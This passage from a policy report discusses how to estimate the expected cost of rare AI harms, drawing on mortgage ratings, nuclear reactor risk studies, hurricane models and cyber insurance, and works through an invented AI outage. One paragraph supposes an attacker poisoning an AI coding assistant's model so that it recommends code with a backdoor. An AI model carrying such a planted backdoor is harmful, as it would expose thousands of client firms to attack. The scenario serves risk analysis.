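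Traders could also profit from models that overvalued their contracts. Warren Buffett warned about this years before the crisis, in his letter to the shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway (2002). Firms often paid derivatives traders a share of "earnings" calculated by a model, and the two parties to a contract could use different models that both showed a profit for years. In extreme cases, Buffett wrote, mark-to-model "degenerates into what I would call mark-to-myth" (reposted on the blog Value Investing World, 2008).

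As trading in mortgage securities largely stopped, banks moved many assets into Level 3, the accounting category for values that depend on unobservable inputs. Citigroup moved $53 billion there between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2008, according to *Does Managerial Opportunism Explain the Differential Pricing of Level 3 Fair Value Estimates?* Bank managers had discretion over the model, its inputs and the level at which they classified an asset.

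Researchers can measure how far investors trust such values by comparing banks' share prices with the assets they report at each level. For example, if the total value of a bank's shares tends to be only 70 cents higher for each extra dollar of Level 3 assets, investors are discounting those assets by 30%. Goh, Li and colleagues, in *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157*, found that investors typically valued Level 3 assets below Level 1 and Level 2 assets between 2008 and 2011, and that the gap narrowed as markets recovered. An early version of the study (2009) found that the value investors placed on mark-to-model assets fell during 2008. Part of the discount probably reflects how hard the assets were to sell, not doubts about the models.

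Investors placed a higher value on the Level 3 assets of firms that volunteered information about how they checked their estimates, according to *Voluntary fair value disclosures beyond SFAS 157's three-level estimates*. The firms chose whether to disclose, so some of the difference may reflect better checking rather than the disclosure itself.

After the crisis, regulators in the European Union and the United States introduced new rules for rating agencies. Fideres argues that conflicts of interest and weaknesses in the models remain, and that the rules failed to increase competition, since three agencies still issue over 95% of ratings.

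### Calculating the odds of a meltdown

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study of a hypothetical reactor accident that would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. As Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Bartel (2016) reports in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that some experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could know it.

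Later estimates varied enormously. In the mid-1960s, one calculation from limited operating data put the rate of major accidents at no more than one in 500 years of operation, while another method put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a common disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. AEC staff favored a figure of one in 1,000, and experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

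In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the much larger *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. His team drew *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a failure such as a loss of cooling back to combinations of broken valves, dead power supplies and human mistakes. They estimated how often each part fails, multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the paths. The three-step calculation behind the 2% for the invented outage uses the same method on a small scale.

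The 1974 draft put the chance of an accident at one in 17,000, about 60 times higher than the figure of one in a million that Rasmussen had expected to confirm. The main contributors to the risk were small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once. A sudden break in a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on, contributed less.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, published the final version of the study in October 1975. Its press release claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The executive summary similarly compared well-measured frequencies, such as those of plane crashes, with figures from a model. Wellock traces that part of the summary to an AEC commissioner who saw the study as a public relations opportunity.

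After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study greatly understated the possible error. Data on many failures were scarce, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study's team had no adequate way to count failures with a common cause. No set of fault trees can be complete. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

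Other flaws made the estimate too high, such as giving operators no credit for improvising. During a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, for example, staff made emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely. The reviewers also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not check them properly.

In a policy statement on January 18, 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. Staff could still use fault trees to compare designs or rank types of accident, but not to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high. It also calculated that the error range was 13 times too narrow, which supports the reviewers'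 main complaint.

Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The main cooling pumps failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance problem. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. Confusing instruments misled the operators, who turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

The Reactor Safety Study had identified small losses of coolant as an important danger, and had predicted that the containment building would confine the damage from a melting core. Its fault trees did not include operators who misread a meter and turned off the pumps. One accident could not establish whether the estimate of one in 17,000 was right, but it confirmed that the study had found a real weakness. The NRC then funded research on human error, fires and earthquakes, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using such calculations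 more widely.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight accidents in that time that damaged a reactor core. He compared this record with the accident rates that manufacturers claimed for three newer designs. At the highest of those rates, the expected number of accidents over the same number of reactor-years would have been about 0.01.

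| Source of the estimate | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers of three newer designs | 1.4 million to 10 million |
| Risk models of US boiling-water reactors | 12,500 to 250,000 |
| Draft of the Reactor Safety Study (1974) | 17,000 |
| Accident record, as Rose and Sweeting count it | 3,704 |
| Accident record, as Raju counts it | 1,906 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the manufacturers, because the reactors that failed were older and of different designs. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) at the NRC object to treating all reactors as interchangeable. Even among US boiling-water reactors, the calculated risk varies twentyfold. The observed rate also depends on which accidents a researcher includes, and the estimates Siu and colleagues collected range from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years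 to one in 500.

These objections explain some of the several-hundredfold gap between the risk models and the record, but not all of it. Raju found that the manufacturers' figures remained almost impossible to reconcile with the record even if safety had improved exponentially. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* estimated that nuclear accidents cost, on average, about as much per year as building a new plant.

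The models have done better on individual parts. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates used in these models generally agree with operating experience. Combining the parts is harder. Raju gives the example of the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. According to the National Academies, the risk assessments that Japanese companies had made before the accident covered only events that began inside the plant, which excluded tsunamis.

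### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, insurers mostly judged hurricane risk from past claims. Hurricane Hugo had cost them about $4 billion in 1989, and many came to believe that no hurricane could cost more than $7 billion, according to Insurance & Technology. No major hurricane had reached Florida for 17 years, but by the rule of three in the previous section, a gap that long is consistent with major hurricanes arriving as often as about once every six years.

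The modeling firm AIR had introduced its first hurricane model five years earlier, and it projected losses of up to about $60 billion. The modeler Karen Clark later told Business Insurance that some insurers used the model but few believed its results.

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on August 24, 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion, as Churney and Ma (2012) recall. Clients' reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", Churney told Business Insurance (2012). It took them months to accept that insured losses would be $15.5 billion. AIR's estimate was about 16% too low, while the supposed maximum of $7 billion was less than half the actual loss.

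Sources disagree on how many insurers became insolvent after Hurricane Andrew. AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew* counts 11, Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) counts 12, and AXA XL's *Remembering Hurricane Andrew's lessons, 30 years later* gives at least 16. The insolvent insurers left nearly 25,000 claims unpaid, worth $500 million in total, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). The country's largest home insurer, State Farm Fire & Casualty, survived a $4 billion loss only because its parent company gave it emergency capital.

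In November 1992, Clark wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that the storm was "not the 'Big One'" and should not have surprised any insurer. The loss could have been $60 billion if the storm had landed closer to downtown Miami.

Insurers then turned to catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms instead of starting from old claims. For each storm, a model calculates the wind at each insured property and estimates the damage from the building's type and value. This requires far more information about what an insurer covers. Before Andrew, reinsurers had asked their clients only for total premiums by state and type of insurance, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2012). Afterwards they wanted data on the properties themselves. Business Insurance's *Cat models moved from sidelines to central underwriting position* reports that new reinsurers in Bermuda, which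 had no long claims history, relied on models from the start.

A catastrophe model estimates how often storms occur and how severe the losses are, and AIR's success with Andrew tested only the severity estimate. The storm had already landed, so AIR knew its path and strength. Checking a model's estimate of how often such storms occur takes many decades. Much of the story also comes from people who sell models and have reason to remember a success.

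After ten years without a hurricane landfall in Florida, PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) warned that insurers had become too comfortable relying on hurricane models. According to Insurance Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, Clark later estimated that a storm of Andrew's strength passing through Miami would cost more than $200 billion, almost twice what the industry is prepared for.

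### What the better models had, and how much of it AI has

Hurricane modelers could rely on physics. Meteorologists know roughly how a storm weakens over land, and engineers can measure what a given wind does to a roof. Nuclear engineers understood how heat and water behave in a reactor core but were much less sure how operators would behave. No physical law determines how many borrowers will default together or how often an AI model of a given ability will cause harm. In the invented outage, the severity estimate has some basis in client firms' revenue, but the 2% frequency has no basis.

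Repeated events can partly make up for missing theory. Reactor parts fail often enough for engineers to correct their estimates, and hurricane modelers can compare their calculations with the damage from each storm. AI developers can likewise check their estimates against common faults, but not against a whole outage. Their evidence also goes out of date faster, because a reactor runs for decades while developers replace AI models within months. The NRC staff's objection to pooling unlike reactors therefore applies even more strongly to pooling AI incidents from several years or several developers.

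An estimate's independence depends less on who pays for it than on who loses money if it is wrong. The insurance industry paid for hurricane models, but an insurer that accepted too low an estimate could go bankrupt. Companies that issued mortgage securities gained when ratings were too high, and investors bore most of the losses. The AEC wanted a reassuring answer from the Reactor Safety Study, but an outside professor using a systematic method gave it a less reassuring one. The pressure to reassure affected the study's summary more than its numbers.

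AI developers are more like the issuers of mortgage securities than the insurers. In the invented case, the developer bears only $2 million of the $200 million expected annual cost, so underestimating the risk would cost it little. It also holds most of the data that an outside analyst would need. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that outsiders can study such events, but few AI risk estimates have had that kind of scrutiny.

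Publishing their assumptions is the one condition that AI analysts can meet now, without more events or better theory. Murray and colleagues did so with their cyber models. Publication is not enough if nobody can follow the calculation, as the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study found. But because that study was public, they could identify what it had left out, and the NRC could pay for research to fill the gaps.

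The nuclear record also gives a rough idea of how wrong a careful estimate can be. By Raju's count, reactors have damaged their cores about nine times as often as the 1974 draft predicted. An error of that size in the invented case would mean an outage frequency of 18% a year and an expected cost of $1.8 billion. An analyst shouldn't simply multiply by nine, because the draft examined only two American reactors and Raju's count covers the whole world. But 18% is outside the range of 0.3% to 13% calculated in Section 3 for independent errors, and inside the wider range, up to 54%, for errors that all go in the same direction. The failure of Fukushima's generators from a single cause is a good reason to publish the wider range.

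## The objection that the figure comes from a model and not from data

Some critics would reject even a wide published range because it also comes from a model. They object that unprecedented harms have no probability to estimate, and that an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing the inputs. They also object that no later event corrects a mistaken estimate, and that the people who choose the inputs often gain from the result.

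### Two urns and a poisoned coding assistant

In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re argued that much of the extreme risk from AI and cyberattacks can't be priced, because nobody can estimate its probability. Gen Re borrowed an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who studied how people bet when they don't know the odds. Two urns each hold 20 marbles. One has 1 amber marble and 19 blue ones, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20, and a fair price for a bet on it can be calculated. The other has an unknown number of amber marbles, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 1 and the same bet has no fair price.

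Gen Re then describes an imaginary insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each costs $15,000 a year on average and pays up to $2 million, so premiums total $150 million. About 2% of clients have an ordinary incident each year, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. The insurer can expect 200 claims and $50 million of losses, and its own records support both numbers.

Suppose that 4,000 of these clients write software with the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons the assistant's model so that it recommends code containing a backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event. The insurer can calculate the most it could pay, which is 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion, but not how likely it is to pay anything. It could get a probability from a risk model, but in Gen Re's view that number would be only a restated assumption.

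Gen Re therefore recommends limiting the loss in the contract. If each policy paid at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the poisoned assistant could cost the insurer no more than $400 million, or 267% of a year's premiums. The $50 million of ordinary claims would bring the total to 300%, which is roughly where many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying. None of these calculations uses a probability. Lloyd's similarly requires standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed cyberattacks.

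Gen Re's position is traditional in insurance. One of the standard conditions for insuring a risk is that someone can assess its probability and severity. Leung and colleagues trace these conditions to work by Berliner in 1982.

Limiting the contract solves the insurer's problem but not society's. In the invented outage, a limit of $100,000 would cut what insurers pay the 4,000 firms from $1.5 billion to at most $400 million, and the firms would bear at least $1.1 billion. The outage would still cost $10 billion. A regulator deciding whether to require a precaution has no contract to limit and still needs some idea of how likely the outage is.

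### Whether every decision implies a probability

The usual reply to Gen Re is that people who refuse to state a probability act on one anyway. Section 3's precaution, which is to send updates to a hundred firms first, pays for itself only if the outage's frequency is above 1% a year. A regulator who decides whether to require it therefore acts as if the frequency is above or below that threshold. Likewise, if Gen Re's insurer charged $8 million a year for the capped $400 million of coverage, it would lose money on average unless the yearly chance of a poisoned assistant was below 2%.

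The reply is right that nobody can avoid choosing, but a choice doesn't necessarily reveal a single probability. In Ellsberg's best-known experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. If these choices revealed single probabilities, these people would have to think that red and black each have a chance below 50% in the second urn. The chances can't both be below 50%, because they must add up to 100%.

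Defenders of single probabilities regard this pattern as a mistake, because if a person's bets don't fit any consistent set of probabilities, an opponent can offer them a combination of bets that loses them money whatever happens. But this argument applies only to someone who will take either side of a bet at the same price. A person can avoid the loss by setting a lower price for buying the bet than for selling it, and refusing to trade in between. The theory of *imprecise probabilities* develops this idea by representing a belief as a range of probabilities instead of one number.

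For the outage, the range could be the 0.3% to 13% calculated in Section 3. The precaution halves the frequency, which would save between $15 million and $650 million a year. It would be worthwhile at every frequency in the range if it cost $10 million and at none if it cost $700 million, so a regulator could decide either case without choosing a frequency. At the actual price of $50 million, it is worthwhile at only some frequencies in the range, and the regulator needs a further rule. Most such rules in effect choose a single frequency for that decision. For example, a regulator who gives equal weight to both ends of the range makes the same choice as someone who thinks the frequency is 6.65%.

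Imprecise probabilities therefore support Gen Re's refusal to name one number, but not the view that analysis is useless without one. They help only if the range is narrower than 0 to 1. The range for the outage is narrower because the developer has logs of its faults and tests. The poisoned coding assistant is closer to the frosted urn, although an analyst could at least count past cases in which attackers tampered with widely used software.

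### Pindyck's critique of climate models

Even someone who accepts that a probability exists may doubt that a model can estimate it. Climate economists estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, with *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of the climate with one of the economy. The economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, concluded that we can learn very little from these models, because modelers can choose inputs that give almost any result they want. For example, Nordhaus estimated the cost at about $11 a ton, while the economist Nicholas Stern's recommendations implied more than $200.

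Most of the gap comes from the discount rate, which in its simplest form is

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the yearly rate at which people discount well-being just because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives a discount rate of 5.5% if consumption grows by 2% a year. Stern set δ near zero and η at 1, which gives about 2%. Damage of $1 million a century from now counts as about $4,700 today at 5.5% and $138,000 at 2%. Data can't settle which rate to use, because the choice depends partly on what people today owe to later generations. A US government working group used 3%, a rate that all its members could accept.

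The models also need an equation for the damage from warming. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, objects that no theory or data support any particular equation, so modelers make one up. The choice matters most for extreme warming. In a simplified version of his example, suppose that 2.5°C of warming reduces output by 2%. At 7.5°C, the loss is about 16% if damage grows with the square of the temperature and about 36% if it grows with the cube.

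Random simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the modeler has to invent the distributions too. Pindyck tried three plausible distributions for future warming that had the same mean and variance, and they gave very different values for what people should pay to avoid that warming.

The critique applies even more strongly to AI, because climate modelers can at least use physics for part of the calculation. An analyst who wanted a low figure for the outage could get $23 million a year by choosing a frequency of 0.3%, a thin tail and a value of $2.5 million for a statistical life. One who wanted a high figure could get $5.6 billion a year by choosing a frequency of 13% and a tail index of 1, with losses capped at $10 trillion. Earlier sections gave a reason for considering each of these values. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 240, compared with about 18 for Nordhaus and Stern.

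Two of Pindyck's objections apply less to the outage estimate. One concerns the discount rate, which hardly affects this estimate because the loss comes within days of the fault, though it greatly affects estimates for extinction. The other is that outsiders can't evaluate the equations in large climate models. The outage estimate is a single multiplication that anyone can check, but the cyber simulations of Murray and colleagues are much harder to follow.

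### Finding the assumption that matters most

Supporters of models answer that a model shows which assumption matters most. The table shows how the outage estimate changes when one input at a time varies over its range from earlier sections. All figures are invented.

| Input changed | Lowest expected cost per year | Highest expected cost per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, 0.3% to 13% | $30 million | $1.3 billion | 43 |
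| Tail index, 2 to 1 | $200 million | $860 million | 4.3 |
| Value of a statistical life, $2.5 million to $14.2 million | $155 million | $225 million | 1.5 |

People who disagree about the total should therefore start with the frequency, because even much better evidence on the value of a life would hardly narrow the range.

Pindyck uses a similar finding to argue against climate models. He says that once people agree on a discount rate, they nearly have the social cost of carbon and hardly need the model. But economists can be confident that the discount rate explains most of the gap between estimates of $11 and $200 because they can run the same model with different rates. Without the models, they might have mistaken that gap for a disagreement about the climate.

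Pindyck accepts a modest version of this reply. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes him as writing that the best anyone can do for now is "a simple sensitivity analysis on key parameters", which he considers more informative than random simulation. But such an analysis can't reveal what the model leaves out. For example, the table has no row for an outage that spreads to banks, because the $10 billion estimate assumes the outage doesn't spread to them.

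### Asking experts about catastrophes directly

Pindyck's alternative is to ask experts how likely the worst outcomes are, without modeling everything that leads to them. In his example, experts give a 20% chance that climate change will reduce output by 10% in 50 years, a 10% chance that it will reduce output by 30%, and a 5% chance of 50%. The expected loss is 2% + 3% + 2.5%, or 7.5% of output at that time. Discounting over 50 years reduces this to 1.7% at a rate of 3%, or 4.6% at 1%. Dividing the value of avoiding these outcomes by the emissions cuts needed gives a rough social cost of carbon. Pindyck admits that this is also a model and still depends on the discount rate, but it is easy to follow.

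Experts could describe the invented outage in the same way.

| Loss from one outage (invented) | Chance per year | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1.6% | $80 million |
| $20 billion | 0.35% | $70 million |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | $50 million |
| Total | 2% | $200 million |

The table shows that a quarter of the $200 million comes from an outage expected once in 2,000 years. A reader who finds that row unbelievable can delete it.

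Pindyck expects experts to agree more easily about catastrophes than about the details of a model. The evidence on AI suggests otherwise, since the worried and unworried groups described in Section 3 still disagreed widely after weeks of discussion. Asking experts directly avoids made-up equations, but it doesn't resolve that disagreement. It also leaves out the separate quantities that a developer could measure, such as the share of faults that pass testing.

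### What two decades of cyber insurance taught insurers

An inaccurate estimate does less harm if later events expose the error. Cyber insurers should have been well placed to discover their errors, because they received a steady flow of claims and had their own money at stake. The market developed after a 2002 California law required companies to report breaches of personal data, which led to lawsuits and demand for coverage. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and charge less to clients that used them.

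Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this never happened. Companies had no duty to report most incidents other than data breaches, and usually kept them secret. Attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next. The industry failed to predict a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers responded by doubling or tripling many clients' premiums. Insurers' claims files often omit which protections a client had, because lawyers fear that the details would help someone sue. Most insurers still base premiums on a client's revenue and industry rather than its security.

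Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to learn about, partly because victims and insurers may not know that AI was involved. They make an exception for harms that are frequent and hard to hide, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

Terrorism insurers have had far fewer events to learn from. Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable* reports that when the modeling firm AIR placed Washington, D.C., in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator complained that such models relied on too little data about human behavior. Another modeling firm, RMS, pointed out in a paper for Congress that terrorists also learn from each other's experience.

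Boardman (2004), in *Known Unknowns*, called terrorism insurance a "delusion." Government support for it was supposed to be temporary. Bougen, in *Imagining Systemic Risk*, notes that the 2002 law was to last three years, but Congress extended it in 2005 and 2007. Congress renewed it again in 2015. Sixteen years after the law passed, Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018) titled their paper on the program *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing*. No attack in the United States since 2001 has come close to that day's losses, so insurers still can't tell whether their estimates for such an attack are accurate.

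### How much a crude estimate can get right

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that every new risk begins without loss data. He notes that insurers price cyber insurance crudely but still profit from it, because a client's size and industry predict total claims fairly well.

Trout and his opponents are partly discussing different questions. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that crude premiums may keep insurers solvent. Their main evidence is that insurers can't distinguish careful clients from careless ones, which would be a serious problem for comparing two AI developers but a smaller one for estimating the total cost of a harm. However, insurers' profits are weak evidence about catastrophes, because insurers exclude some of the largest cyberattacks from coverage and can raise premiums after a bad year. Neither measure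 would help an analyst whose first estimate of a rare outage was wrong.

Trout's other example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, and a government report put it at one in 20,000. Trout says that only the insurers had the right order of magnitude. By Raju's count of reactor accidents in the previous section, the insurers' figure was about five times too high and the government's about ten times too low. By Rose and Sweeting's count, the insurers' figure was nine times too high and the government's five times too low. The comparison is also uncertain because a "serious incident" may not involve damage to the reactor core. Both estimates came within about a factor of ten using very little data, but the example doesn't show that insurers were better than the government's engineers.

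### Testing the steps before the outage

An analyst can find some errors without waiting for an outage. Suppose one expert thinks that 10% of the developer's faults pass testing, and another thinks that 2% do. They agree on everything else, so they estimate outage frequencies of 2% and 0.4% a year. Ten years without an outage is only about 17% more likely if the second expert is right, so it would provide almost no evidence about which expert is right. Now suppose the developer runs the planted-fault trial from Section 3, and its tests miss eight faults out of 100. That result is about 150 times more likely if the first expert is right.

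Trout points out that such tests are cheap to run on AI systems because people can attack or overload them on purpose, unlike a working nuclear plant. Experts can also forecast near misses, such as how many faulty updates will reach at least ten client firms next year. They should record their forecasts before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust the forecasts afterwards.

The tests can't correct every step. Planting faults doesn't show whether a fault that passes testing will spread to thousands of firms, and even a well-tested step can change when attackers adapt. Mandatory reporting would add evidence that private testing can't provide. In 2022, the United States passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, twenty years after California's law on data breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend starting much sooner for AI.

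### Who gains from the answer

The people who know most about a model's inputs often have a reason to prefer a particular result. A developer would like a low expected cost, and controls the fault logs that could show a high one. Insurers have coverage to sell, and modeling firms have software to sell. Campaigners who want strict rules would prefer a high figure, and so might researchers whose funding depends on the danger.

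An outside check on the estimate doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer chooses who does the checking. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes plans under which private organizations would certify AI developers. In 2026 Connecticut created a pilot program that may include up to five such organizations. Under these plans, developers would typically select and pay their certifiers, which rewards leniency, as it did with the agencies that rated mortgage securities. Large companies may also insure themselves through subsidiaries, which Trout considers too dependent on their parent companies to restrain them. Trout also has an interest, since he works for the AIUC, although he completed the research before joining.

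Funding can create a similar suspicion on the other side. Carpenter, the lead author of *Dark Speculation*, acknowledges support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. The paper includes its equations, so a skeptic can check whether the conclusions follow, which is a better test of the work than its funding.

A model can also make an opinion look like a scientific result. Pindyck calls this a "veneer of scientific legitimacy" and cites the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which predicted that the world would run out of natural resources and its economies would collapse. The models added growth rates to a simple argument that ignored how rising prices lead people to use less of a resource and find substitutes. In his view, people trusted the results partly because they came from a computer. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurers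 Gauge Risks of Terrorism* reports that, within about two years of September 11, insurance executives said actuaries could estimate the damage from terrorist attacks much as they did for hurricanes. Even if the executives were right about the damage, insurers still had to estimate how often attacks would happen.

Estimates from people with opposing interests can be more useful than one from someone who claims to have none, as long as both sides publish their inputs. Suppose the developer estimates a frequency of 0.4% and a loss of $10 billion, or $40 million a year, while a campaign group estimates 5% and $40 billion, or $2 billion a year. The totals differ by a factor of 50 because the frequencies differ by a factor of 12.5 and the losses by a factor of 4. Since the frequencies differ more, an outside reviewer would begin with the developer's fault logs, and the developer would find it hard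 to explain refusing to share them.

Publishing a range makes the estimate look less precise, but each side can quote whichever end it likes. With the range in Section 3, the developer could correctly cite $30 million and the campaigners $1.3 billion. An analyst can limit this by deciding how to set the range before seeing the result, and by stating which evidence would move the estimate toward either end.

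### Relying on observed losses alone

Someone who accepts all these objections might prefer to count only losses that have happened, which for an unprecedented harm total zero. Declining to estimate a cost isn't the same as claiming it is zero, but readers of a total tend to count a missing value as zero (see Section 4).

Insurers treated terrorism in much this way before the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012) reports that the price of coverage that included terrorism rose from almost zero to a very high level after the attacks, and that buyers purchased much less protection. Regulators had paid little or no attention to whether insurers could survive such a loss. Relying on past data made the estimate too low before the attacks and gave insurers no reliable way to correct it afterwards.

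An estimate that uses only data still requires an assumption about how to read the data. Suppose ten years pass without the invented outage. Dividing the number of outages by the number of years gives a frequency of zero. A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, gives 1 ÷ 12, or about 8% a year. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 30%. If an outage causes a loss of $10 billion, the expected cost is zero, $830 million or $3 billion a year, depending on the method. The $10 billion is also an estimate, since a record without outages contains no losses to average.

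### Rules that need no probability

People can also make decisions without estimating an expected cost. Under a strict form of the *precautionary principle*, a developer may not release a model until it has shown that the model is safe. This rule protects against harms nobody can estimate, but it gives no weight to the model's benefits until the developer has shown that it is safe. The rule can also contradict itself when keeping a model in use and withdrawing it are both dangerous. If hospitals rely on an AI model to schedule staff, withdrawing it suddenly might harm the patients the rule is meant to protect.

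Insurers that exclude AI from their policies may impose a similar rule without intending to. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. An exclusion that protects an insurer from a rare catastrophe can therefore prevent ordinary uses of AI.

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the invented developer's model is worth $3 billion a year to society, not counting losses from any outage.

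| Option (invented) | Year without an outage | Year with an outage | Average at a 2% frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send updates to all clients at once | $3 billion | −$7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Send updates to a hundred firms first | $2.95 billion | −$7.05 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Withdraw the model | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Withdrawing the model is the best option under maximin, because zero is better than a loss of $7 billion. The precaution ranks last because it costs an extra $50 million, and making the outage half as likely doesn't affect a maximin ranking. Withdrawing the model would be the best choice on average only if the outage frequency without the precaution were above about 59% a year, which is higher than even the widest range in Section 3.

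The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a poor rule for most regulation, but thinks it can make sense when regulators face Knightian uncertainty and the worst outcome is catastrophic. The case for it weakens if avoiding that outcome would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large benefits. Carpenter and colleagues report that Sunstein argues regulators must account for Knightian uncertainty because they can't eliminate it.

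The outage does not meet these conditions, since its losses are limited and withdrawing the model would sacrifice $3 billion a year. A ban on AI assistance with making a deadly pathogen fits them better. The worst outcome could be millions of deaths, nobody can reliably estimate how often it would happen, and most users would lose nothing from the ban. The ban becomes harder to justify if it also blocks vaccine research, because the rule itself could then do great harm.

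A *capability threshold* requires a developer to act when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut a model down if it showed such an ability. The developer only has to test whether the model could do what an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons does, and nobody has to estimate how many terrorists would use it.

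Thresholds depend on those tests being accurate and recent. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which access to a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack. That result applies only to the model tested, so a developer needs to test each more capable model. Thresholds also don't address harms that require no dangerous ability. The invented outage comes from an ordinary software fault, so a model could pass every capability test and still cause it.

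Someone also has to decide where to set the threshold and what to do when a model crosses it. Suppose the required safeguards cost $1 billion a year and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. On average, they are worth the price only if the catastrophe would otherwise have at least a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Lawmakers could require the safeguards without estimating that chance, perhaps because they would rather pay too much than risk the catastrophe. But if the chance were one in a million a year, the safeguards would cost a thousand times the expected loss they prevent.

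## Using the estimate in taxes, liability and permits

A government that has estimated the expected cost of the hypothetical outage could charge the developer for the risk every year, make it pay after an outage, or limit how widely it may release the model. Not all of these policies need an estimate in advance, and an error in the estimate would change some decisions but not others.

### A charge of $200 million or $1.1 billion

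A tax equal to the harm an activity does to others gives whoever causes the harm a reason to reduce it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea of these *Pigouvian* taxes to the economist Arthur Pigou, who defended them in 1920.

For the outage, the right charge depends partly on whether the client firms understand the risk. The 300 deaths account for $60 million of the $200 million a year, and they are an external cost because the patients are not the developer's customers. The other $140 million is lost business at the client firms. If the firms understood the risk, they would pay less for the model, so the developer would already bear those expected losses. If they overlook it, as assumed here, the charge has to cover those losses too, which makes it $200 million a year.

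That figure also assumes a tail index of 2. If the index is 1.1 and the possible loss has no cap, the average outage costs $55 billion and the charge is $1.1 billion a year. The table shows how much each of several decisions would save society on its own under each assumption. All figures are invented.

| Decision | Cost per year | Saving if the expected cost is $200 million | Saving if it is $1.1 billion | Best choice |
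|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send updates to a hundred firms first, which halves the frequency | $50 million | $100 million | $550 million | Do it in both cases |
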